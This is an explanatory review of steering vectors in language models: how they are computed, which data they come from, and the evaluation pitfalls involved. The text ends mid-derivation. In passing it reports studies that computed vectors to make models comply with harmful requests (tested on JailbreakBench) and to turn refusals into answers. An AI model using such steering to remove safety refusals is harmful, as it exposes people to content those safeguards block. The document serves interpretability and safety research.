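# Steering vectors in language models: how the direction is computed and whether it should come from the evaluation task

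## What a steering vector is and which data it depends on

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it processes text, to change what it writes. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) built a vector that steers chat models to answer in German by recording the models' internal state on German texts and on their English counterparts, then averaging the differences. Other vectors make a model refuse fewer requests, agree less readily with the user, or repeat fewer popular misconceptions. The method takes little compute because it needs only some runs of the model and no retraining. It also requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of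 up to about 32 billion parameters.

Researchers have to choose the examples used to estimate the vector. Some take them from the task they will score the model on, and others compute the vector beforehand on separate data.

### How adding a vector changes the output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so every token has a running sum that builds up through the layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, an activation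 has 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation h by a matrix W that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The product Wh contains a score for each possible next token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

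To steer, the researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation there with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a single number. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. Because later layers only add to the running sum, the added vector travels on to all of them, as Akar points out.

If researchers added the vector after the last layer, each token's score would change by α times the dot product of v with that token's row of W. In practice, they mostly add it in the middle of the stack or later. The remaining layers then compute on altered activations, and no short formula gives the result, so researchers have to run the model to measure the effect.

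### The mean difference, worked by hand

The commonest way to get v starts from contrast pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the behaviour to be steered. Write a(x⁺) for the activation on the input that shows the behaviour and a(x⁻) for the activation on its counterpart, both taken at the same layer. With N pairs the mean difference is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

The examples need not come in pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another. Where no matched counterparts exist, it uses the whole dataset as the negative set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for paired data, subtracting the averages gives the same vector as averaging the differences within pairs.

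Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The model produces (4, 1) and (2, 3) on two texts that show the behaviour, and (1, 2) and (1, 0) on their counterparts that don't. The positive examples average (3, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1), so the difference is v = (2, 1). Averaging the differences within each pair, (3, −1) and (1, 3), also gives (2, 1).

A fifth text, not used in the calculation, has activation (0, 2). In this simplified example, the vocabulary has two tokens, "Yes" and "No". The first number in an activation is the score of "Yes", and the second is the score of "No".

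| α | Steered activation | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 1) | 5% |
| 0 | (0, 2) | 12% |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 27% |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 50% |
| 3 | (6, 5) | 73% |

The vector works as intended, but it depends heavily on the choice of examples. With the first pair alone, v would be (3, −1), and at α = 1 the fifth text would already have an 88% chance of "Yes". With the second pair alone, v would be (1, 3), and the same α would lower the chance of "Yes" from 12% to 2%. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the influence of any single pair, but it doesn't remove a quirk that all the pairs share.

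The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales every vector to length one, while Venhoff and colleagues scale theirs to the size of the model's mean activation. The same strength, such as 5, may therefore change the activations far more in one study than in another.

### Where the method came from

The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), which used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 write out a given sentence exactly. The search nearly always succeeded, and the average vector for positive reviews minus the average for negative reviews could flip the sentiment of a new sentence. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, June 2023) computed mean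 differences from the model's own activations. It recorded the outputs of individual attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) on true and false answers, and shifted the outputs of the most informative heads in the direction from the false mean to the true mean. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough, by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the result to the residual stream. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) used such directions more broadly, both to detect a concept in a model's activations and to control it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) averaged over hundreds of multiple-choice pairs for behaviours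 such as sycophancy. Later studies, which often cite this paper as Rimsky et al., commonly start from its method.

### Three jobs for data

After computing a steering vector, researchers still have to choose the layer and the strength, α, because an extracted vector "gives a direction but not a strength" (*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, 2026) and does not determine the layer either. If α is too small, the vector does nothing, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large values degrade the text. Researchers therefore need an extraction set to compute the vector, more data to choose the layer and strength, and a test set to report the result. A development set consists of examples kept apart from the test set and used to compute the vector, choose the settings, or both.

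Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use separate data to find the direction, set its strength and report results. For SST-2, a collection of sentences with sentiment labels, they use 67,349 examples for the direction, 872 for the strength and 1,821 for the results. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the split is 491, 163 and 163. They use the test questions only once, after fixing everything else. They add their vector to a sparse re-encoding of the activation, but the data split would be the same if they added it to the activation itself.

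Panickssery and colleagues were less strict. They scored their vectors on 50 held-out questions per behaviour and chose the best layer by trying all layers on those same questions. Choosing the best of many settings on the test set favours settings that scored well partly by chance, so the reported effect is probably a little too large. The choice of layer still looks sound, because the effect peaked at or near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model across the behaviours they tested, which would be unlikely if the peaks were noise.

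A leak of this sort can also favour the method that a study finds to be worse. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compares extracted vectors with an adapter (a small add-on to the model) trained on the same behaviour. It sets the strength of each vector on 200 instructions and scores everything on 800 others, but it also uses those 800 to select the best of six kinds of extracted vector. This selection favoured the vectors, yet they still scored worse than the adapter by 0.17 to 0.68 on average over nine behaviours.

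The three jobs can use data from different sources, so the phrase "computed beforehand" is ambiguous. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues uses no benchmark data. However, they still tuned the layer and the strength, and tuning these on the target task (the task on which the steered model will be scored) would let information about that task influence the steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) prevents this for the format of the answers by fixing the direction, layer, token position and strength before scoring any of its test formats.

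### Four places to get the extraction set

The data closest to the evaluation task is the test inputs themselves. Zou and colleagues run each question through the model twice, once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one. They then steer on that question with the difference, which they call a contrast vector. This needs no answer key, so it is not cheating in the ordinary sense, but their version takes more than three times the computation when the model is used. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), on models that take speech as input, also gives the extra computation as a reason for moving from a vector per input to a shared one. *Learning to Steer* (2025), on models that handle images and text, points out that someone must supply a suitable pair of contrasting prompts for every new input. A good score with this method shows that a vector that works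 exists for each input and that the model can be made to compute it, but not that any one vector would work for all of them.

More often, researchers extract the vector from another split of the same benchmark. This is called matched extraction, because the extraction set and the test set come from the same distribution. Subramani and colleagues averaged their sentiment vectors over 100 sentences of each kind from the validation split of a Yelp review dataset and scored on the test split. Li and colleagues divided TruthfulQA in two and steered each half with directions computed from the other, so they never steered a question with a direction computed from it. Such a result supports the claim that the vector works on new questions of the same sort, but leaves open whether it captures the behaviour or something about the benchmark. For example, every input in Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice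 pairs ends in the letter A or B. They accepted that success in that format would not be enough, so they also scored free-form answers.

Computing the vector from a separate dataset for the same behaviour removes some of this doubt. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) computed a vector that makes models comply with harmful requests, using 128 harmful instructions from four collections and 128 harmless ones from a fifth. They tested it on the 100 harmful instructions in a sixth, JailbreakBench. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is more systematic and tests vectors from each of several question sets on the others. If a vector works in these tests, it has transferred from one setting to another. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may be poor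 or the two datasets may measure slightly different behaviours.

General concept data is the furthest from the test, since it has no particular connection with the target task. The two words "Love" and "Hate" are an extreme case. Zou and colleagues used a larger set to compute a fixed vector for TruthfulQA. They took everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and paired prompts for truthful and untruthful answers, and they said they chose such distant material "to prevent information leakage". Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters answered 35.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without steering, 42.4% with the fixed vector from Alpaca and 54.0% with contrast vectors computed from the questions themselves. For the 7-billion-parameter model the figures were 31.0%, 34.1% and 47.9%. The gap between the two methods can't be attributed entirely to the data source, because contrast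 vectors, unlike the fixed vector, also change from one question to the next.

Computing a vector from general data also carries a risk, because its effect may differ in strength on the evaluation task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) computed vectors for writing-style traits in one setting and applied them to summaries and emails, where many of the traits appeared at a markedly different strength. Both the vector and its α came from the original setting, so either could have caused the difference.

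These four labels describe how the extraction set relates to the test set, and one vector can fall under more than one of them. For example, Li and colleagues also tested their TruthfulQA directions, with all settings unchanged, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, three question sets built for other purposes. Their result is matched extraction on TruthfulQA and transfer on the other three.

It makes sense to compute a steering vector from examples of the evaluation task when the goal is to improve a model's performance on that task. But a researcher who claims to have found the model's direction for honesty needs to show that it works on data that wasn't used to compute it. The choice of data therefore depends partly on what the researcher wants to claim.

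## Choosing the contrasting examples and the tokens to read

A mean difference depends on the texts the model processes and the tokens at which the researcher records activations.

Researchers build contrast pairs in several ways. In the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, both halves of a pair contain the same question and the same two answers. One half ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the remaining letter, so the halves differ by only one token. Researchers can also keep the question and reverse the instruction. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts to elicit a behaviour and five to elicit its opposite or neutral answers. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples per behaviour. Other contrasts use finished responses, such as refusals and helpful answers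 written by a model.

Very short sentences leave the least room for accidental differences between contrasting examples. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses one template with 100 subjects per concept, which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The sentences in each pair match exactly in length and syntax, but they differ in a word as well as in an emotion, so the vector may partly encode the word "happy" as well as the emotion.

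### Differences nobody intended

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list what else often differs between the two sets of prompts: length, syntax, the overlap in words, answer format and the framing of the task. To see how such a difference gets into the vector, write the difference within pair i as

a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻) = b + c + eᵢ

where b comes from the behaviour, c from an accidental difference that all the pairs share, and eᵢ from whatever is peculiar to that pair. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the e terms towards zero and leaves b + c. If the positive answer is always the longer one, more data only gives a more exact estimate of behaviour plus length. Reversing the accident in half of the pairs removes it, because c and −c cancel. In a multiple-choice set, this means putting the positive answer under A in half of the questions and under B in the rest.

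*What Does Activation Steering Control?* shows what can happen when the answer letters are fixed. Its experiments use NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected while computing the vectors, then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters in the test questions. A vector towards "expected" should now steer the model towards whichever letter stands for "expected", but if it encodes the letter, it will still steer the model towards C.

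When the answer letters were reassigned, steering mostly favoured the target's old letter over its meaning. With the original letters, steering raised the target option over its alternative by 4.63 units of log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the target's old letter gained 3.00 over the alternative's old letter, while the option with the intended meaning lost 0.33. The letter had a larger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments. But on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the meaning had the larger effect. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the letter had the larger effect on average over four models, but the meaning had the larger effect in Qwen.

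Wang and colleagues try to prevent unwanted differences by constructing the pairs automatically. Most of their vectors replace a word with a related one, for instance "treasury" with "bank". Each half of a pair asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. "Money" and "finance" appear in both lists, "teller" and "account" point to "bank", and "bonds" and "reserve" point to "treasury". GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters cut these to about 130:

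- A set of rules removes lists that contain the answer, a variant of it or a near-synonym, lists with empty clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks, among other things, that the two lists belong to the same domain and match in style.
- A linear classifier, trained on the steered model's own activations, has to tell the positive lists from the negative ones.
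- A last step merges near-duplicates.

The filters catch faults that the researchers found in the raw lists, such as "teaching" as a clue for "teacher", clues from railway travel for a contrast between "airport" and "harbor", and positive lists of bare nouns paired with negative lists of prose definitions.

GPT-4o also rated the steered sentences from 0 (no shift towards the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.28 on sentences that already suited "bank" or another target word, 0.66 on sentences that suited the word to be replaced, and 0.18 on unrelated sentences. Removing one filter at a time lowered the 1.28 to 1.18 for the rules, 1.11 for the GPT-4o check, 0.84 for the classifier and 1.26 for the merging. The classifier therefore matters most, although it doesn't separate wanted differences from unwanted ones, so two sets that differed only in length would pass it easily.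 Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding contrasts that the model barely represents, and less from removing artefacts.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues compared their clue lists with multiple-choice pairs for two behaviours. For refusal, the score on requests that the model should decline rose from 0.46 without steering to 1.36 with the multiple-choice vector and 1.66 with the clue-list vector. On harmless requests, where a high score means needless refusal, the scores were 0.08, 0.58 and 0.28, in the same order. Vectors for honesty in place of flattery gave nearly the same pattern. The clue lists produced a stronger and more selective vector, but that vector was averaged over three contrasts (refusing against complying, explaining and role-playing), which could account for part of the gain.

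Unwanted content is hard to avoid when the two sides of the contrast are whole datasets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) examined which concepts mean-difference vectors bring out in a model's answers to different prompts. For most combinations of model and layer, the concepts had little in common, and the paper describes the vectors as mixtures of unrelated topics. One exception, a vector computed from a safety dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, brought out very consistent concepts.

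A mixed vector may still steer well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. Some of what a vector takes from its prompts apparently has little effect on the measured behaviour, though it might affect something else.

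### Which token to read

Every token has its own activation, so the same pairs can give many different vectors depending on which token is read. Akar lists token position as one of the main differences between extraction methods. Zou and colleagues read the last token by default, reasoning that its activation can draw on all the tokens before it.

A small change in which token is read can greatly affect how well steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares tokens over 512 concepts. Two of the tokens are chat-template markers that open and close the header naming a speaker. Steering towards moods succeeded about 73% of the time with the opening marker and 99% with the closing marker.

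*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that, for vectors that represent a language, averaging over all tokens works better than using only the last one. Every word of a text reflects its language, so the average includes that information even when the last token is a full stop.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, made the most systematic comparison. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B towards 20 targets in four families. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were moods or styles, such as anger or heavy use of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and giving nonsensical answers. They used 16 source prompts for each target and tested on separate everyday questions that didn't name the target, such as "What supports creativity?". A response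 counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable, which ruled out responses like "cat cat cat".

The experiments compared three kinds of source text: an instruction with a question, the instruction and question followed by an answer that showed the behaviour, and the answer alone. For each text, they used the activations from either the last token or the average over all tokens. The way of adding the vector and the range of layers and strengths searched stayed the same throughout. Results were averaged over several methods of turning activations into a vector (five for Llama and Gemma, four for Qwen).

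| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Instruction and question | All, averaged | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Instruction, question and answer | All, averaged | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
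| Answer alone | All, averaged | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Answers alone were the worst source for an emoji vector, even though an emoji-filled answer is the most obvious place to look for one. Vectors computed from the last token of prompts without any answer scored 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors averaged over all the tokens of the answers.

Ye and colleagues explain this by what the model is doing at each token. When a text stops just before the behaviour begins, the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. They call the activation at the last token of such a text an execution-boundary state. After the answer, the activation mainly reflects what the text already contains, and adding it to the model's activations on another text won't necessarily make the model produce the behaviour again.

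They then wrote prompts that stop at this point. The prompt for the target "dog" contains an instruction to mention dogs, three examples of such answers, a new question and the start of a reply: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Reading these prompts at the last token raised success to 0.389 for Llama, 0.640 for Qwen and 0.625 for Gemma. With the examples but no instruction, success was much lower, at 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281 respectively.

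This explanation is hard to test with styles, because a model halfway through a cheerful answer is also about to continue it cheerfully. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks that are complete once the model gives the answer, such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors read before the answer again worked far better than vectors from texts that included the answer.

They also removed the boundary component from answer-based vectors, replacing each vector v with v − (v·u / ‖u‖²)u, where u is the boundary direction. For vectors from instruction, question and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. Part of the answer-based vectors' success therefore came from a direction they shared with the boundary vectors.

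There is strong evidence that answers alone are a poor source for steering vectors, but weaker evidence that the activation must come from before the answer, because the answer-only texts also lacked the instruction. The texts with answers in the 16 word tasks lacked it too, containing only a question such as "big" and the answer "small". A fairer comparison keeps the instruction, reads the last token in both cases and changes only whether the answer is present. In that comparison, adding the answer lowered average success from 0.476 to 0.248.

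The size of that drop depends heavily on the method and the target. For mean differences in Gemma, the score was 0.767 without the answer and 0.637 with it. Nearly all of this gap came from refusal, which fell from 0.537 to 0.037. The average over the other three families fell only from 0.843 to 0.836, and vectors for things to mention improved. Refusal affects the overall score this much because each family counts for a quarter of it, even though refusal has one target and 80 test questions while things to mention have 11 targets and 1,100 questions. Averaging over the instruction, question and answer gave 0.786, slightly more than using only the last token of the prompt. So with the plain mean difference, including the instruction seems to matter more than leaving out the answer.

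Reading the activation just before the answer can also bring back the problem with letters. In a multiple-choice question, the model is about to produce a letter at that position, which is where the NormBank vectors came from. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* found that reading the activation at the end of the scenario, before the answer options, removed nearly all of the pull towards the old letter.

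### Subtracting what the prompts have in common

Even a good boundary prompt brings unrelated material with it. The activation after "I feel less stressed with my" also reflects the question about stress and the expectation of a noun. To measure this, Ye and colleagues ran the final question and the start of the reply without the instruction and examples. The activation at the last token stayed similar, with a cosine similarity to the full version of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

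Their remedy, tail subtraction, subtracts the activation on this shortened version from the activation on the full prompt and averages the differences over the prompts. It worked better than ordinary contrast pairs, in which the negative prompt has a neutral instruction, neutral examples and its own reply. For averages, success rose from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen and from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama.

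Tail subtraction also builds contrast pairs, but it breaks the rule that both halves should have the same length, because one half lacks the instruction and all the examples. Its success suggests that matching the words just before the reading point matters more than matching the whole text.

All these success rates are the best that Ye and colleagues found across the layers and strengths they searched. They used the same questions to choose the settings and to score them, so the rates show how well a source can do at its best settings. To check whether the search had created the ranking, they chose the settings on some questions and scored on others, over five random splits. Vectors from prompts read at the last token still had higher success rates than vectors from averaged answers, by 0.198 in Llama, 0.287 in Qwen and 0.281 in Gemma.

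The absolute scores also depend on the judge. When Gemma-3-27B replaced the usual judge, Qwen2.5-14B, the score for Gemma's prompt-only vectors rose from 0.586 to 0.879. Vectors from averaged answers still scored lowest in all three models, but the gap between their scores and those of the prompt-only vectors shrank in each.

### Examples from the model's own training data

The examples that taught a model to refuse may also be the best ones for computing a refusal vector. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genesis Steering* on Tülu-3-8B, whose developers have published its fine-tuning datasets (the examples used to train it after the initial training on general text). They computed each vector as the difference between the mean activations for 128 requests paired with a refusal and 128 paired with a helpful answer. They read the activations at the last token of the request,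 so the response only determined which group an example belonged to. As a control, they also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model and, as far as anyone knows, wasn't trained on any of these datasets.

Their measure is the share of test prompts on which at least one of the tested strengths turns a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal, without garbling the text. It averages the shares for these two changes. Because the best strength can differ from prompt to prompt, this too measures what steering could achieve if the strength were chosen separately for each prompt.

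| Source of the examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, refusals left out of the fine-tuning data | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, refusals included in the fine-tuning data | Refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
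| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| CoCoNot, both sides from the fine-tuning data | Yes | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| Multiple-choice pairs, averaged over the answer | No | 0.459 | 0.089 |
| Random direction | – | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| Multiple-choice pairs, read at the letter | No | 0.168 | 0.033 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data give stronger vectors than external data. Across the seven datasets in the main comparison on Tülu, the fine-tuning sets average 0.957 and the external sets average 0.891, but most of that gap comes from one external set, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the external average is 0.945. HH-RLHF, which Tülu was not fine-tuned on, beats two of the three fine-tuning sets, and the CoCoNot refusals that the developers left out of fine-tuning do as well as the ones they included. When both sides of the CoCoNot contrast come from the fine-tuning data, the score drops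 to 0.658.

The results on Llama, the control, support the same conclusion. If training on the examples made them useful, the advantage should be smaller on Llama, but it is larger, at 0.090 against 0.066 on the other model. The datasets also rank in nearly the same order on both models, so some of them are better for computing a refusal vector whichever of the two the researcher steers.

The paper also argues mathematically that the difference between the average activations for refusals and for helpful answers gives the shortest way across the boundary between them. The proof assumes that the activations on the fine-tuning data form a symmetric, ellipsoid-shaped cloud, and that the boundary is flat and perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes. By symmetry, the two averages then differ only along that axis, so their difference is perpendicular to the boundary. The proof is sound under these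 assumptions, but it uses nothing specific to training data, so any other dataset with the same kind of cloud and the same boundary would give the same direction.

Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model was fine-tuned on, using measures such as how predictable a response is to the model. On Tülu, vectors from the 128 highest-ranked examples per side scored 0.974 to 0.979. Vectors from ten random selections of the same size scored between 0.949 and 0.981, so there is little sign that the ranking helped. On Llama, the highest-ranked examples did worse than random ones.

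The worst score on Llama was 0.489, against an average of 0.943 for random selections. In that case, the ranking had chosen 41 refusals but only 5 helpful answers from CoCoNot, and 29 refusals but 74 helpful answers from WildJailbreak, so the vector contrasted the two datasets as well as the two behaviours. Bodin and colleagues say this imbalance partly explains the low score, although vectors on Tülu that pointed about as far away from the overall direction worked well.

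Bodin and colleagues found that multiple-choice pairs gave a vector no better than a random direction when they read the activations at the answer letter. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of pairs on a model of the same family and got a clear increase in refusals. Bodin and colleagues steered at a single layer, which they chose because it suited their other vectors, and a different layer might have helped. The choice of token explains at least some of the weakness, since averaging the activations over the answer raised the score on Tülu from 0.168 to 0.459.

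### How many examples are enough

The direction stabilizes with fairly few examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun found cosine similarities above 0.9 with 100 samples and above 0.95 with 150, and used 250 by default. Bodin and colleagues computed a vector from their whole pool of more than 10,000 examples, and it scored 0.973 on Tülu, within the range of scores for vectors from ten random selections of 256.

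A short calculation shows why the gains flatten. Let μ be the vector that an unlimited number of pairs would give, and s² the average squared distance of a single pair's difference from μ. With N independent pairs, the computed vector has an average squared length of

‖μ‖² + s²/N

where the second term is noise. If ‖μ‖² is 1 and s² is 10, ten pairs give a squared length of 2, half of it noise, and a cosine similarity to μ of about 0.71. A hundred pairs give 1.1 and a similarity of about 0.95. Going on to a thousand adds less than 0.05.

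Bas and Novak studied how the number of examples affects the range of usable steering strengths (α) in Llama 3.1 8B. With few examples, the behaviour peaked at a low α and then declined. With more examples, it kept growing at higher values, and the text collapsed only at a higher α. They conclude that ten examples are enough to find the direction, while a hundred or more reduce the noise and allow stronger steering. They plot this pattern for only one of their 50 behaviours, a vegan persona, so the numbers may not carry over to others.

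The formula suggests two reasons for the pattern. First, noise pushes the activation in directions unrelated to the behaviour, which damages the text without strengthening the effect. Second, noise makes the vector longer, and Bas and Novak observed that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrinks as the set grows. Unless the researcher rescales the vectors to a common length, the same α pushes harder when the set is small. In the example above, ten pairs give a push about a third larger than a hundred pairs do. This difference in length may partly explain why large sets seem to tolerate greater strength.

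A set of examples can also contain less independent material than its size suggests. The 200 examples per behaviour in Bas and Novak's standard set come from five positive and five negative prompts, each repeated with 20 questions. Adding questions averages out the quirks of individual questions, but an odd phrase in one positive prompt, for example, still appears in a fifth of the positive examples. To reduce its influence, the researcher has to write more prompts.

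## Turning activations into a direction

Once researchers have recorded the activations, they need a rule for turning them into one vector. The simplest is the mean difference. Most alternatives compute the vector from the same activations in a different way, but some researchers instead search for a vector that makes the model write the desired text.

### Subtracting a general average

The average activation over the positive examples makes a poor steering vector by itself, because texts of every kind share a large common part and averaging keeps it. The mean difference removes this part by subtracting the negative examples. But a topic such as weddings has no natural opposite. Mean-centring therefore subtracts the average over general texts:

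v = μ⁺ − μ_all

Some of the general texts may also mention weddings. If their share is p and the remaining texts have mean activation μ⁻, then μ_all = pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻, which gives v = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The overlap shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction, as long as the wedding texts in the general set resemble the positive examples.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar contrast to compare steering methods on 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that contain it. All concepts share one negative set of 72 ordinary responses, which saves money. The steered model writes these negative responses, so each vector also contains whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from the steered model's. A programming concept's vector also partly encodes "code", because its positive examples come from coding tasks while 70% of the negative ones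 are plain text.

### The direction of largest variation

Zou and colleagues take the first principal component of the differences between examples. Write dᵢ for the difference within pair i and d̄ for the average difference. The component is the vector u of length one that maximises

Σ [u · (dᵢ − d̄)]²

Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5). In both, the behaviour raises the first number by 1, and the average difference is (1, 0). Subtracting this average leaves (0, 5) and (0, −5), which vary only in the second number, so the first principal component is (0, 1) and excludes the change that the pairs share. The component is the direction of largest variation, which may come from the topic, text length or anything else that differs between pairs.

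Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, in the extreme case where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector, but the principal component of the differences is undefined because the differences don't vary.

Reversing the order of a random half of the pairs avoids this problem, because the shared change then varies in sign and counts as variation. With many pairs like those in the example, the variance would be 1 along the first number and 25 along the second, so the component would still be (0, 1). If the second number changed by only 0.5 up or down, its variance would be 0.25 and the component would be (1, 0). This version works when the shared change is larger than the differences between pairs.

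A principal component takes little computation to find, but its sign is arbitrary because (0, 1) and (0, −1) fit equally well. The researcher needs labelled examples to tell which of the two points toward the behaviour.

### The weights of a classifier

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates from an activation a whether the example is positive. It computes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

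and training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights w then serve as the steering vector. The inputs can be the same as for a mean difference: *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes both from 50 positive and 50 negative texts.

If w and b start at zero and there are the same number of positive and negative examples, the first training step moves w in the direction of the mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is because the probe initially gives every example a probability of 50%, so the step adds each positive activation to w and subtracts each negative one, all scaled by the same factor. Later steps depart from this direction as the probe gives more weight to the activation components that separate the two groups most reliably.

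Suppose the positive examples are higher than the negative ones by an average of 4 on the first number and 1 on the second. Within each group, the standard deviation is 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.0625 = 16. The second number gets nearly all the weight, although the averages differ more on the first. Used as a steering vector, these weights would shift the second number and barely change the first. That is a good choice only if the later layers use the second number to produce the behaviour.

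*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows a similar pattern in real activations. Positive and negative examples overlap considerably along the line through their means, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

A probe also overfits easily. When an activation has more numbers than there are examples, some choice of w will almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the labels are random. A small current model has more than 2,000 numbers per activation, so a perfect score on a hundred training examples means little. The researcher has to check the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

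### Choosing attention heads

Li and colleagues use probes to decide where to steer. They train one for each attention head in LLaMA-7B on four fifths of their labelled answers and measure its accuracy on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance, while the best reaches 83.3%. The researchers then steer only the K most accurate heads, adding to the output of each head h

α σₕ θₕ

where θₕ is a direction of length one and σₕ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it. The same α therefore means a shift of the same number of standard deviations in every head. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix before it joins the residual stream, so the whole intervention still adds one constant vector per layer.

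Inference-Time Intervention tried both the probe's weights and the mean difference as the direction θₕ. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, LLaMA-7B reached 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. The steering strength α was tuned separately for each direction. The mean difference scored highest, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe's weights did.

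Selecting heads clearly helped, since steering all of them gave only 35.4%. But the method requires a probe for every head and development data to choose both K and α.

### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li offer a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference. They look for the vector v that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive counterpart, by minimising the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖². This average splits into two parts:

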